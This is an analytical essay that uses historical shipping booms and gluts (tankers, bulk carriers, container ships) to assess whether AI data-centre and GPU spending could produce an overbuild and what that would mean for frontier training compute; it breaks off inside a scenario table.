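*Tanker freight rates and tankship building* (Koopmans, 1939) explains how these three figures interact for oil tankers. The effect of extra demand depends on whether any ships are spare. If owners have laid up some tankers (parked them with few or no crew), a slightly higher rate brings those tankers back, and cargo grows more than rates do. Once every tanker is sailing, owners can add almost no capacity for the next two years, so extra demand sharply raises rates. When demand drops, rates fall towards running cost. The high rates at the peak also lead owners to order new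 tankers, which end the boom when they arrive.

In an illustrative example from the National Academies' *Freight Rate Mechanism in the Short Run*, a 5% rise in rates brings 25% more tonnage into service near the point where owners lay ships up, but only 1% more when the fleet is fully employed. Owners also resist laying up a tanker because lay-up is costly and they hope the market will recover, so they may keep sailing for a time at rates below their operating cost. A fleet can therefore look busy for even longer than the shutdown rule implies.

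*Waves and Oil Tankers* (Randers, 1981) describes this pattern after 1956, when a war closed the Suez Canal and sent tankers on longer voyages, and again in the 1970s. Both times, a couple of years of very high profits led to a huge backlog of orders, followed by years of low rates and laid-up ships. Randers adds that a similar episode in the 1930s prompted Koopmans to write his book. Swings in demand don't fully explain the industry's "feast or famine" patterns, according to *The Level and Structure of Single Voyage Freight Rates in the Short Run*.

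### Ordering on today's rate

An invented example shows how the delay can produce a surplus even when every shipowner is responding to a real shortage. Each ship in a fleet of 100 rents for $20,000 a day, which is the break-even rate, and costs $6,000 a day to run. In year 1, demand rises by 15% and stays there. Each year, shipowners order enough ships to bring the current rate back to $20,000, and the ships arrive two years later. The rates come from the formula used earlier for chips, with an elasticity of 0.2 because cargo owners have few alternatives at short notice.

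| Year | Ships needed to keep the rate at $20,000 | Fleet | Daily rate | New orders | Order book at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | $20,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 115 | 100 | $40,200 | 15 | 15% |
| 2 | 115 | 100 | $40,200 | 15 | 30% |
| 3 | 115 | 115 | $20,000 | 0 | 13% |
| 4 | 115 | 130 | $10,800 | 0 | 0% |

The market needs 15 more ships, and owners order that many in year 1. Those ships are still in the yard in year 2, so the rate stays just as high and owners order another 15. Every ship is at work in all five years, including year 4, when owners earn about half of what they need. The rate is highest just before the surplus. At the end of year 2, only the order book shows that twice as many new ships are coming as the market can use. If demand then grows 3% a year and nobody scraps a ship, the rate takes a little over four years to return to break-even.

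Freight rates swing more when cargo owners respond less to price. Brancaccio and colleagues cite an estimate that commodity trade falls about 1% when freight rates rise 1%. With that response, the rate would rise only to $23,000 and fall only to $17,700. Actual rates have moved far more than that within months, so the estimate probably describes adjustment over a longer period.

The delay also affects the price of used ships. A ship that can sail now earns about $25 million after running costs in years 1 and 2, before one ordered today could arrive. A used ship can therefore sell for more than a new one, and Haralambides and Thanopoulou (2014) discuss this as a sign of where the market is in its cycle. In November 2026, Musk insisted on chips that were already switched on, which reflects a similar premium.

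### Do owners make a mistake?

An owner who counted the 15 ships already on order in year 2 would order none. Greenwood and Hanson (2015), in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, argue that real owners neglect part of this. They studied dry bulk ships, which carry unpackaged commodities such as iron ore, coal and grain, from 1976 to 2010. Their test asks whether a ship's earnings today predict what a buyer will make from it later. The return over one period is

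$$R_{t+1} = \frac{\Pi_{t+1} + P_{t+1}}{P_t} - 1$$

where *P* is the price of a used ship and *Π* is what it earns after running costs. Suppose someone pays $60 million for a ship in a boom, earns $12 million in the first year and can then sell it for $40 million. The return is −13%, although the ship was profitable to run every day.

Greenwood and Hanson found that when earnings are high, used ships are expensive and owners order more new ones, but later returns are low. They explain this with two errors by owners, who expect a surge in demand to last longer than it does and underestimate how many ships their competitors will order in response. The first error also occurred in the telecom boom, and the second is similar to a railway company not allowing for a rival's parallel line.

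The low returns alone do not prove that investors made a mistake. Investors may accept lower returns in good times because they feel less exposed to risk, and some research on shipping attributes part of the pattern to this. Under either explanation, high earnings today predict lower returns on the capital invested in ships.

Owners also don't simply order based on today's freight rate. Michail and Melas (2023) found support for a "wait and see" attitude among container ship investors when freight rates change unexpectedly. In 2025 container rates fell about 13%, yet owners ordered a record 4.8 million TEU of new ships, according to Ship Management International's *Container ship order book hits new record high*. (A TEU is the space taken up by one twenty-foot container.) The toy example oversimplifies the timing, but the surplus can arrive even later if owners wait before ordering.

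Delays in building ships also hold back orders. *Time to Build and Fluctuations in Bulk Shipping* (Kalouptsidi, 2014) models owners who look ahead when they buy and scrap ships. The model is estimated from the prices of used ships, which reflect what buyers expect a ship to earn over the rest of its life. The paper compares three cases: building takes longer in booms, as it does in reality; building time is constant; and ships arrive at once. Moving from the first case to the last lowers freight rates but makes investment larger and more volatile. So although delays keep rates high in a boom, faster shipyards would not have prevented overbuilding. The same reasoning suggests that shortages of power and chips may be limiting how much AI data center owners overbuild.

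### Bulk carriers before and after 2008

In the mid-2000s, China's imports of raw materials grew so fast that dry bulk shipping rates stayed high for years. Owners responded by ordering more ships, and the backlog of orders rose sevenfold between 2003 and 2008, according to Brancaccio and colleagues. Shipyards filled up, and the time to build a ship almost doubled during the boom of 2006. The Baltic Dry Index, the usual measure of dry bulk rates, reached a record 11,793 on 20 May 2008. By 5 December it had fallen 94% to 663, according to FreightWaves' *Drewry warns about dry bulk shipping outlook*.

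Anyone watching only the idle share of the dry bulk fleet would have missed both the peak and the crash. The figures come from UNCTAD's *Review of Maritime Transport 2010*, an annual survey by the United Nations trade body. The last column divides cargo by the fleet's carrying capacity to measure how much work each ship did.

| Year | Main bulk cargoes (million tons) | Fleet at start of year (million tons of capacity) | Idle share at year-end | Tons carried per ton of capacity |
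|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 1,849 | 346 | 0.9% | 5.35 |
| 2007 | 1,972 | 368 | 0.9% | 5.37 |
| 2008 | 2,079 | 391 | 0.9% | 5.32 |
| 2009 | 2,102 | 418 | 0.6% | 5.02 |

At the end of 2008, a few weeks after rates bottomed out, the idle share was the same as in the two boom years. A year later it was lower. The idle share can reveal a surplus, as it did in 1990, when 8.5% of the dry bulk fleet was idle. Brancaccio and colleagues write that the recession idled the existing fleet, and some ships no doubt waited weeks for a cargo in autumn 2008, but the year-end counts barely reflect this.

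Cargo volumes barely explain the crash either. Dry bulk trade grew 4.7% over 2008 as a whole, according to UNCTAD's *Review of Maritime Transport 2009 describes challenging times ahead for shipping industry* (2009), and the main cargoes grew another 1% in 2009. But the financial crisis hit trade abruptly in the last months of 2008, leaving a great deal of spare capacity in a fleet that had none during the boom. That demand shock started the slump, and the order book made recovery much harder.

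When the recession struck, ships equal to another 70% of the fleet were due by 2012. If all of them had been delivered evenly over four years with no scrapping, the fleet would have grown 14% a year, about three times as fast as trade had grown in 2008. Owners postponed or cancelled many of them. Even so, the trade magazine Dry Cargo International expected deliveries to rise by 40% or more in 2010 and the fleet to grow by over 10%. In May 2009 the consultancy Drewry warned that the order book would burden the industry for years. The index recovered for a while, but it fell again by about two-thirds between May 2010 and May 2011, according to UNCTAD's *Review of Maritime Transport 2011*.

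### Slow steaming

Container lines dealt with their surplus partly by sailing more slowly. UNCTAD reports that demand for container shipping fell 9% in 2009 while the fleet grew 5%, and about 500 container ships stood idle in January 2010. The idle ships understated the surplus, because by then 43% of the larger container ships were on services that their operators had slowed from about 25 knots to 20–22. Some later slowed to 17–19 knots.

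Suppose a shipping line promises a sailing every week on a route where a round trip takes 40 days at sea and 16 in port. The trip lasts eight weeks, so the line needs eight ships. If it adds a ninth, each round trip can last nine weeks, and the ships can spend 47 days at sea and slow to about 21 knots. Customers still get one sailing a week with the same capacity, but the line now uses 12.5% more ships, and none of them is idle.

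When fuel is expensive, slowing down also saves enough money to cover its costs. A ship's daily fuel consumption rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so at 21 knots it burns about 38% less fuel per day and, because the voyage takes longer, about 28% less over the whole trip. This is why the practice began when oil was expensive in 2008 and spread once ships were plentiful.

UNCTAD estimates that slow steaming put about 134 extra ships to work, and that the work done per ton of capacity fell 26% between 2008 and 2010. The 26% includes an assumed 10% fall in cargo, so slow steaming explains a fall of at most about 18%. At the end of May 2010, the slowest sailings alone absorbed 554,000 TEU, about as much as owners had laid up, so counting only idle ships would have missed at least half of the surplus.

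The tactic also kept the surplus from showing in prices. According to Baird Maritime's *The shipping market in 2010 and beyond*, freight rates rose from very low to peak levels early in 2010 and stayed there for half a year, and by November only 120 ships were idle. Growing trade caused much of the rise in rates, but so did operators who kept capacity off the market. Sellers can therefore keep rates up for a time if enough of them hold back capacity.

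GPUs can slow-steam too. An owner can cap a chip's power draw, and the duty cycle stays high while the chip does less work.

### Container ships after the pandemic

The 2021 boom was largest for container ships. Brancaccio and colleagues' index of the rates for hiring them rose almost tenfold. Hardly any ships were spare, but part of the shortage came from port congestion, which rose 45%. A ship waiting outside a harbour counts as employed even though it is delivering nothing. When the queues cleared, the same fleet could move more cargo.

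Owners had ordered heavily in the meantime. The order book was 11% of the fleet in 2020 and 2021, according to UNCTAD's latest review, as reported in *A Growing, Aging Global Fleet Faces a New Era of Shipping Disruption* (Schuler, 2026). By August 2023 it had reached 7.8 million TEU (ISL, *SSMR Vol. 04*), a little under 30% of the fleet. By then rates had fallen most of the way back to their old level, and the expected glut seemed to have arrived.

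In November 2023 the Houthi movement in Yemen began attacking ships in the Red Sea. During 2024, 90% of the capacity that normally uses the Suez Canal went round the Cape of Good Hope instead, according to *Container Shipping Market Overview & Outlook December 2024* (2024) from the shipowners' association BIMCO. Trips between Europe and China took about 30% longer, so each ship completed fewer of them. The market tightened even though the fleet was growing faster than in any year since 2010.

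BIMCO's forecasts from that month give a rough idea of how much surplus the detour was hiding. BIMCO expected the supply of ships in 2026 to be 46% above 2019, while cargo growth would raise demand for them by only 22%. If the market was in balance in 2019, that is a surplus of about 20% on normal routes. BIMCO also estimates that a full return to Suez would cut demand for ships by about 10%, so the detour hides a little over half of the surplus. The true surplus is probably smaller, because container volumes grew nearly 5% in 2025 and 5.1% in the first seven months of 2026.

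The long detour delayed the glut. It also kept earnings high enough to pay for more ships, and the order book has grown to more than 14 million TEU, about 42% of the fleet, as Schuler (2026) reports in *Container Shipping Faces 2027 Pressure as Huge Orderbook Hits the Water*. Owners have scrapped almost nothing. The fleet has gained 10 million TEU in five and a half years and lost less than 300,000, according to MarineLink's *By the Numbers* (2026).

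Rates gave mixed signals throughout. One index jumped 80% in 30 days in mid-2026 as importers hurried to ship goods ahead of possible tariffs, according to *BIMCO’s Container Shipping Market Overview & Outlook* (Cyprus Shipping News, 2026). In the same month, Drewry's *Container Forecaster* (2026) said that resilient demand was masking a "gathering capacity storm". BIMCO expects the fleet to grow 9% in 2027, up from 4.6% in 2026, and demand for ships to grow by at most 4.5%. Some lines have started sending ships through Suez again.

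By late 2026, wars had therefore postponed this glut for three years, and it had still not arrived. An investor who bet on it in 2023 because of the order book would have been wrong throughout. Anything that makes each task use more computing, such as agents that work for hours on a single request, could similarly delay an AI glut.

### Peaks without a glut

Fleets were fully employed and rates were exceptional before the tanker gluts after 1956 and in the 1970s, and before the bulk carrier glut after 2008. But these cases are a biased sample, because people write books about spectacular crashes. Greenwood and Hanson's result partly addresses this bias, because they used every year of their data, including the quiet ones. Their result holds on average, so there can be exceptions.

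Freight rates fell sharply early in the China boom. The Baltic Dry Index dropped from over 6,000 in December 2004 to under 2,000 by August 2005, but the boom continued, and the index rose to nearly 12,000 in 2008. Demand grew fast enough to use the new ships as they came, and only 0.6% of the fleet was idle at the end of both 2004 and 2005. The order book was growing then too, so a large order book alone doesn't show that a glut is coming.

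The 2021 boom is a better-controlled comparison because it also affected bulk carriers. Their rates rose sharply, though less than in 2006–2008, and then fell. In 2023 a bulk carrier still cost an average of $14,000 a day to hire, well above the cost of crewing and maintaining one. No lasting glut followed, and owners had ordered far fewer of these ships. UNCTAD puts the order book for bulk carriers at only 14% of the fleet in 2026. Shipyards helped keep it low by giving priority to more profitable container ships, which pushed the wait for a new bulk carrier above two and a half years by April 2025, according to IFCHOR GALBRAITHS's *Average lead time for new bulk carrier orders*.

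The container and bulk fleets were both busy and earning well in 2021, but container ship owners then ordered far more new ships relative to the size of their fleet. Before any scrapping, a 42% order book delivered over four years adds about 9% a year to the container fleet, while a 14% order book delivered over three years adds about 4.5% a year to the bulk fleet. Cargo typically grows by a few per cent a year, so the bulk fleet's growth is manageable and the container fleet's probably isn't. Whether an order book causes a glut depends on how fast demand grows while the ships are being delivered. Demand for AI computing has grown many times faster than cargo, so an order book that would cause a glut of ships could be modest for GPUs.

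## Can limits on chips and power prevent a glut?

Nobody publishes an order book for GPUs, but company filings and forecasts allow an estimate. Relative to the equipment already in use, GPU orders are far larger than shipping lines' orders are relative to their fleets. Most people who expect no glut accept this but argue that chip factories and power suppliers can't fill the orders fast enough for supply to overtake demand.

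### The AI order book

Fitzgerald counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by the four largest companies from July to September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The Microsoft figures below are the four-company totals minus the other three companies' spending.

| Company | Capital spending, July–September 2026 | Rise in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | 118% |
| Google | $51.4 billion | 114% |
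| Microsoft | about $45 billion | about 30% |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | 80% |

To meet their forecasts for 2026, the four must spend another $205–225 billion by the end of December. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Google expects a significant increase, but neither has given a figure. Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely, which would be about 37% more than in 2026.

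Contracts extend further into the future. Google's filing, as reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), shows $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September. It also shows $152 billion in other obligations, including $130.5 billion for data centre and energy leases that had not yet begun.

We can compare such promises with the equipment in use from the previous quarter's filing by Google's parent company, Alphabet (2026). At the end of June, the servers, network equipment and data centres in service had cost $247 billion. Assets not yet in service had cost $123 billion, up from $79 billion six months earlier. Zitron used the same item in other companies' accounts to estimate how many chips were in warehouses. Purchase commitments were $811 billion, more than three times the cost of the infrastructure in service, whereas container lines are worried about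 an order book equal to 42% of their fleet.

The comparison is a little unfair to Alphabet because its commitments include electricity, licences for video and other content, and parts for the TPU systems it sells to other companies. Some also run well past 2030, by which time much of today's equipment will have been retired. But Alphabet has already spent the $123 billion on unfinished assets, and that alone equals half of what it has in service.

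NVIDIA expects revenue of $130 billion in the quarter ending in January 2027, according to *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026). That would bring its revenue for the financial year to about $420 billion, and growth of 75% would add about $315 billion the following year, for a total of about $735 billion. Fitzgerald's estimate implies that the four hyperscalers would raise their spending by about $270 billion. Even if all of that increase went to NVIDIA, other buyers would have to supply the remaining $45 billion or so, and many of them are neoclouds and labs for which credit has tightened.

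### How fast spending must grow

To estimate what this means for rents, suppose that equipment lasts five years, that NVIDIA's sales doubled each year up to now, that next year's sales match its outlook, and that chips start work as soon as they arrive. The NVIDIA equipment in use in January 2027 will then have cost, in billions of dollars,

$$420 + 210 + 105 + 53 + 26 = 814$$

Over the following year, deliveries add $735 billion, equal to 90% of the installed base at the start of the year, and the oldest $26 billion retires. The base grows to $1,523 billion, 1.87 times its starting value.

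The illustrative $50,000 chip must bring in about $16,700 a year to break even, or a third of its price. By the same ratio, the whole fleet must bring in about $270 billion a year in January 2027 and $510 billion a year in January 2028. Both figures are too low, because they leave out most buildings and all the chips that other companies make. If GPUs earned exactly their break-even income today, spending on computing would have to rise 87% within a year to keep them there. Rents are now well above that level, so owners could still break even if spending grew somewhat more slowly.

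| Average income today, relative to break-even | Growth in spending needed by January 2028 | Growth needed each year to January 2029, if NVIDIA's sales rise another 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87% | 84% |
| 1.5 times | 25% | 50% |
| 2 times | none | 30% |
| 3 times | none | 6% |

"Spending" here includes whatever a company like Meta earns from the chips it keeps for itself. Nobody publishes the average income for all GPUs, so choosing a row takes some guesswork. In March 2026, one-year H100 contracts were priced at twice a hyperscaler's full cost. New Blackwell leases earn more than that, and many older contracts earn less. If the average is about double, the market could absorb 2027 deliveries at break-even without any growth in spending, and 2028 deliveries with growth of 30% a year. Spending on large AI models rose 8% in November alone, which would be enough for every row if that pace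 lasted. An industry-wide loss in 2027 therefore looks unlikely unless spending stalls. Avoiding one in 2028 depends much more on continued growth.

The owner of a three-year-old chip may still lose money in a year when the fleet as a whole breaks even. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of work by Epoch AI, estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. If spending on computing grows only 1.87-fold, the price of a unit of computing falls by 43%. New chips can absorb that drop because they do more work per dollar than old ones.

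### Baker's party for TSMC

Shipyards could add enough ships to swamp the market within a few years. Baker thinks the AI industry can't swamp its own market that way because of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, including NVIDIA's. A chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build, and TSMC would bear the losses if orders dried up, so it expands more slowly than its customers want. Podcast Digest's *Watts, Wafers, and the Future of AI Infra* (2026) summarises a spring 2026 interview in which Baker said that NVIDIA could sell $2–3 trillion of GPUs in 2026 and 2027 if TSMC did as Huang wished, and that beyond some limit this would be an overbuild. He added that investors should thank TSMC if no bubble comes.

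On NVIDIA's present outlook, its sales over those two years will total about $1.2 trillion, roughly half of what Baker feared. That supports his view that something is holding supply back. There are also signs of unmet demand. Amazon's cloud business is sold out into 2028, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026). Baker noticed that Anthropic's Claude Opus was using 70% fewer tokens to answer the same question and took this as a sign of rationing. He guessed that with enough computing power, Anthropic would already have had annualized revenue of $100–200 billion, rather than about $45 billion. His guess is rough, since shorter answers may also reflect a more efficient model, but even half the unmet demand it implies would keep a great many chips busy.

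Memory is a second limit, because the makers of high-bandwidth memory can't add factories quickly either. Power is a third limit. If the four hyperscalers spent a trillion dollars in a year entirely on AI sites, at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, they would add about 26 gigawatts, while all the world's AI computing now draws only tens of gigawatts. Local opposition can stop a site, and even sites that face none take time to connect to power.

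Power has so far slowed the build-out without stopping it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity in a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The record for computing capacity at one site has grown faster, doubling every seven months, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025. These figures cover only the largest sites, and power may be much harder to find elsewhere. But power limits that allow the biggest projects to more than double every year don't guarantee that supply will stay behind demand.

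TSMC's caution does not rule out a glut either. Baker himself says that this caution would break down if Intel or Samsung became a credible second source with 30% or more of the market, and he puts TSMC's lead over them at only 9 to 15 months. He also described a plan by SpaceX and Tesla to build a huge American chip factory with Intel's help. TSMC's own reasons for restraint may weaken too, because its customers' promises to pay make building another factory less risky. NVIDIA now owes its suppliers $390 billion, and Alphabet signs contracts that reserve future production capacity.

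TSMC's caution limits how many chips arrive each year, but a glut could still form if demand stopped growing. In 2008 shipyards were full and behind schedule, yet dry bulk shipping rates collapsed when trade did.

### How a bottleneck can make a glut worse

A delay gives demand time to catch up, as the detour around Africa did for container ships. It can also lead buyers to order too many chips. Suppose the market needs 150,000 chips at the break-even rent of $1.91, but only 100,000 are working because another 50,000 are in storage, waiting for power. With a demand elasticity of 1, the rent is $2.87 until the power arrives, and companies that look only at the rent order 50,000 more chips. If the power and the new chips then arrive together, 200,000 chips are working and the rent drops to $1.43, well below break-even. If demand had grown by a third during the wait, the rent would have settled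 at break-even.

Larger sites make a sudden release of supply more likely, because one grid connection can power hundreds of thousands of GPUs. SemiAnalysis blamed November's fall in GPU rental prices on supply that included about 600 megawatts from NVIDIA and several neoclouds, which is less than a single gigawatt site adds.

Delays are expensive even if the market stays tight. If the illustrative chip sits in a warehouse for a year and newer chips still force its retirement five years after delivery, its owner needs to earn $2.38 an hour instead of $1.91. The newsletter Second Order by TKN describes the wait between signing a contract and handing over the capacity as the main difficulty for builders who depend on loans. It cites $40 billion of SpaceX GPU leases whose payments start only on delivery in 2027.

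Scarcity also raises the price of chips. NVIDIA reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to October, so products it sold for $100 cost about $25 to make. If more manufacturing capacity and stronger competitors cut that margin to 50%, the same products would sell for $50. Suppose this lowered the cost of the illustrative chip, including its share of the building, from $50,000 to $30,000. A new owner would then need only $1.30 an hour to break even, and competition would push rents towards that level. Owners who had paid the higher price would have to recover it from those lower rents, so people who buy chips while supply is limited risk a loss when the limit eases.

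Baker also expects GPUs to last 10 to 15 years, because old ones can process users' prompts while new ones generate the answers. A longer lifespan would lower the rent owners need to break even, but almost no GPUs would be retired, so a surplus would last until demand outgrew it.

### Paying for the order book

Free cash flow is the cash a company's business generates, less its capital spending. By Fitzgerald's count, the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta fell from $209 billion in the twelve months to September 2025 to $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. More than half of the fall came in the last three months, when free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Raising capital spending from about $730 billion to $1 trillion a year would take an extra $270 billion a year, more than four times the remaining free cash flow.

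Alphabet has clearly and quickly moved on from paying for AI out of its own cash. Its capital spending in the third quarter was 121% of its operating cash flow, which left free cash flow at minus $9.1 billion, the second negative quarter in a row (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Some of this won't recur, because Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine that quarter and built up stocks of parts for the TPU systems it sells. Its operating income also rose 30%. But in the first nine months of 2026 it sold about $80 billion of bonds and $62 billion of shares, including $10 billion of shares to Berkshire Hathaway. The total was more than its capital spending over the same period. It had also stopped buying back its own shares.

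Meta's free cash flow was minus $2.12 billion, and the company told shareholders in a filing that it might need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026). In October Meta launched a $35 billion share sale, which it plans to follow with a separate $60 billion share programme. It also plans to issue non-voting shares, which would raise money while protecting Zuckerberg's control, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

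None of these companies is close to running out of money. Alphabet had $242 billion of cash and securities in June, although a third of that was SpaceX shares that it could not yet sell freely. "We can fund this plan," Amazon told analysts in October. Epoch AI concluded in an August study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing, though lending has tightened since. A company that spends its own profits can keep building for years after investors lose faith, whereas one that sells shares and bonds needs their agreement every few months. Outside investors may therefore stop an overbuild early, but they may also stop funding every company at once, as they did with the telecom carriers in 2001.

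### Which promises bind

If demand in 2028 were lower than expected, the size of the surplus would depend on how much buyers could cancel. Alphabet's June filing gives the clearest breakdown.

| Alphabet's promises, 30 June 2026 | Amount | What it would take to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with more than a year to run, mostly for chips and other hardware | $707 billion | Fixed or guaranteed, and due mostly by 2030. Energy contracts carry termination fees |
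| Other purchases, including open orders | about $104 billion | Depends on the supplier |
| Leases not yet begun | $85 billion | Not cancellable for between 1 and 26 years |
| Guarantees of other companies' bills | $51 billion | Due only if those companies default, and some can be bought out |

The table excludes forecasts of capital spending because companies don't have to meet them. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October, and Amazon and Google could drop their 2027 expectations without penalty.

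About 87% of Alphabet's purchase commitments were fixed or guaranteed. If that share still held in September, about $800 billion was firmly committed. Spread evenly to the end of 2030, that would be nearly $190 billion a year, close to Alphabet's whole capital budget for 2026. The true yearly figure is lower because some energy contracts last until 2054, but the contracts still commit Alphabet to heavy spending whatever happens to rents. Alphabet says the amounts can change with the timing of deliveries, and it could sell surplus TPU systems to other companies. Its guarantees nearly doubled in three months, to $98.5 billion. If a tenant it has backed fails, Alphabet can take over the data centre or sublet it, though subletting would be difficult in a general surplus.

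Meta's position is similar. *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) puts its AI commitments at $455 billion, about 21 months of revenue at its latest rate. Meta has also promised to lease data centres in Texas from 2028 and Louisiana from 2029. These will cost $41 billion to build.

The labs' promises are as strict on paper but weaker in practice, because a lab may be unable to pay. Anthropic has take-or-pay contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft for at least $278.5 billion, about six times its annualized revenue in May. If it couldn't pay, the cloud companies would still have to take the hardware they had ordered to serve it. After the 2008 crash, shipowners postponed or cancelled many of their orders and still faced years of low rates. Alphabet has left itself less room to postpone or cancel its orders.

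## What would an overbuild do to frontier compute and training budgets?

Much of the capacity on order will arrive whether or not demand keeps up, because companies such as Alphabet can cancel little of it. AI labs would be among the first to benefit if computing became cheap. But an overbuild would reduce orders for new chips, and it might reduce the labs' funding. Forecasts of AI progress often start from the amount of computing used in training, so they depend on whether cheaper computing would outweigh the drop in chip orders and any loss of funding.

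### The arithmetic behind compute forecasts

Frontier training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train the most capable models. For a single model it is

$$C = \frac{B}{P}$$

The compute used in a training run equals *B*/*P*, where *B* is what the developer spends on computing for the run and *P* is the price of one operation. Training compute can therefore grow only if developers spend more or operations get cheaper. Suppose a GPU rents for $2.40 an hour and performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed. A dollar then buys 6×10¹⁷ operations, and $100 million buys 6×10²⁵.

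Epoch AI has broken down past growth in training compute by hardware instead of spending. Among frontier models since 2018, the number of chips in a run grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold, accounting for about 40%, 33% and 27% of the growth. Multiplied together, these give 3.6-fold growth a year, a little below the 4.17-fold that Epoch AI measured directly, because many models lack data on one of the three factors.

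More chips and longer runs cost more, so they belong in *B*. Faster chips belong in *P*, but they also cost more, so the price of an operation falls by less than the speed rises. Epoch AI estimates elsewhere that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If that rate applies to training, spending per run must have grown about 3.2-fold a year to produce 4.17-fold growth in compute, so spending explains more than 80% of the growth. This agrees with Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, which attributes most of the growth since 2010 to larger budgets.

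Estimates of the overall trend vary with the models and the years they cover.

| What Epoch AI measured | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of notable models since 2010 | 4.4-fold |
| Training compute of frontier models since 2018 | 4.2-fold |
| Training compute of frontier language models since 2020 | 5-fold (probably 4 to 6) |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
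| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4-fold |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3-fold |

The last three rows come from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### Where forecasters assume that the money continues

A forecast that extends these trends is mostly a forecast of what companies will be willing to spend. In 2024 Epoch AI recommended 4–5 times a year as the baseline for future growth in training compute, before any allowance for bottlenecks. In another study that year, on whether scaling could continue until 2030, it estimated the supply for each bottleneck and the largest training run that supply would allow. It noted that developers would have to be willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not thoroughly analyze whether they would. These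 estimates therefore give a ceiling on training compute, and a forecaster who uses that ceiling as a prediction assumes that developers will spend enough to reach it.

Growth in training compute could slow even without an overbuild. Training runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer that trains for too long finishes with an outdated model. Epoch AI expects runs to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027, though it could happen anytime from 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth would drop from 4.17-fold a year to about 2.7-fold. Developers could make up the difference by training on more chips.

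Larger clusters also take longer to build. Epoch AI calculated that if each tenfold increase in a lab's stock of computing added a year to the time needed to build more, a giant cluster that the trend puts around 2030 would arrive around 2035. Training runs could still grow fivefold a year for one or two more years if labs gave them a larger share of their chips. Slower growth in 2028 would therefore be weak evidence of a glut.

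### Cheaper now, scarcer later

Suppose a glut cuts rents by 60%, and the same weak demand forces a lab to cut its computing budget by 40%. The lab has 0.6 of its old money and pays 0.4 of the old price, so it can buy

$$\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 1.5$$

times as much computing as before. A lab gains whenever its budget falls by a smaller proportion than the price.

If every chip stays busy during a glut, the average customer must get more compute. When capacity grows by 50%, customers' total use also grows by 50%, however little they pay for it. A lab's share of that compute equals its share of total spending on compute, so the lab gets less compute only if its share falls by a larger factor than capacity grows.

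Long contracts can reverse the result. If the lab has committed half of its old budget to compute providers at the old prices, those contracts still supply half of its former compute. But they leave only a tenth of the old budget to spend at the new price, which buys another quarter of its former compute. The lab ends up with 25% less compute than before the glut. This case is realistic because Anthropic has signed very large take-or-pay contracts. Providers might agree to lower prices, though, because a lab that failed could pay them nothing.

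The second, slower effect is that companies order fewer chips when rents are below break-even. The old chips keep running, so the world's computing capacity doesn't shrink, but its growth slows. Epoch AI estimates that capacity grew 2.6-fold in the past year, so companies installed about 62% of today's capacity in that year. If they installed the same amount each year from now on, capacity would grow by 62% in the first year, 38% in the second and 28% in the third.

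Earlier gluts did benefit users, such as the British households that burned cheaper coal after the Railway Mania. The closest precedent, the H100 market of 2024, is less encouraging. Many start-ups had given up training their own models, and cheap chips did not make them frontier developers again. An established lab with money to spend is much better placed to use a glut than a start-up that hopes to become one.

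### Three paths to 2029

The paths below follow an invented lab for three years. In all of them, companies installed 62% of the world's capacity during 2026, no chips retire, and a dollar of capital spending buys 30% more capacity each year.

If scarcity continues, capital spending grows 70% a year, the recent rate among hyperscalers. The price of computing falls only as fast as chips improve, and the lab raises its budget 2.3-fold a year.

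In a glut with solvent labs, capital spending also rises 70% in 2027 because companies are committed to it, but customers spend only about 20% more on computing, and the price of computing halves. Companies then halve their capital spending in 2028 and keep it at that level, while the lab can keep raising its budget because it has paying customers.

In a funding stop, investors withdraw from both labs and landlords early in 2027. Capital spending stays at its 2026 level that year, as builders abandon some projects, then falls 60%. The lab cuts its budget by 40% and pays the old rent on half its former computing until 2028, by which time its landlords have renegotiated or gone bankrupt.

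| Path | Measure (2026 = 1) | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued scarcity | World capacity | 2.4 | 5.4 | 12.1 |
| | Price the lab pays | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| | Lab's budget | 2.3 | 5.3 | 12.3 |
| | **Lab's compute** | **3.0** | **9.0** | **27** |
| Glut, solvent labs | World capacity | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| | Price the lab pays | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| | Lab's budget | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
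| | **Lab's compute** | **3.0** | **4.9** | **7.4** |
| Funding stop | World capacity | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
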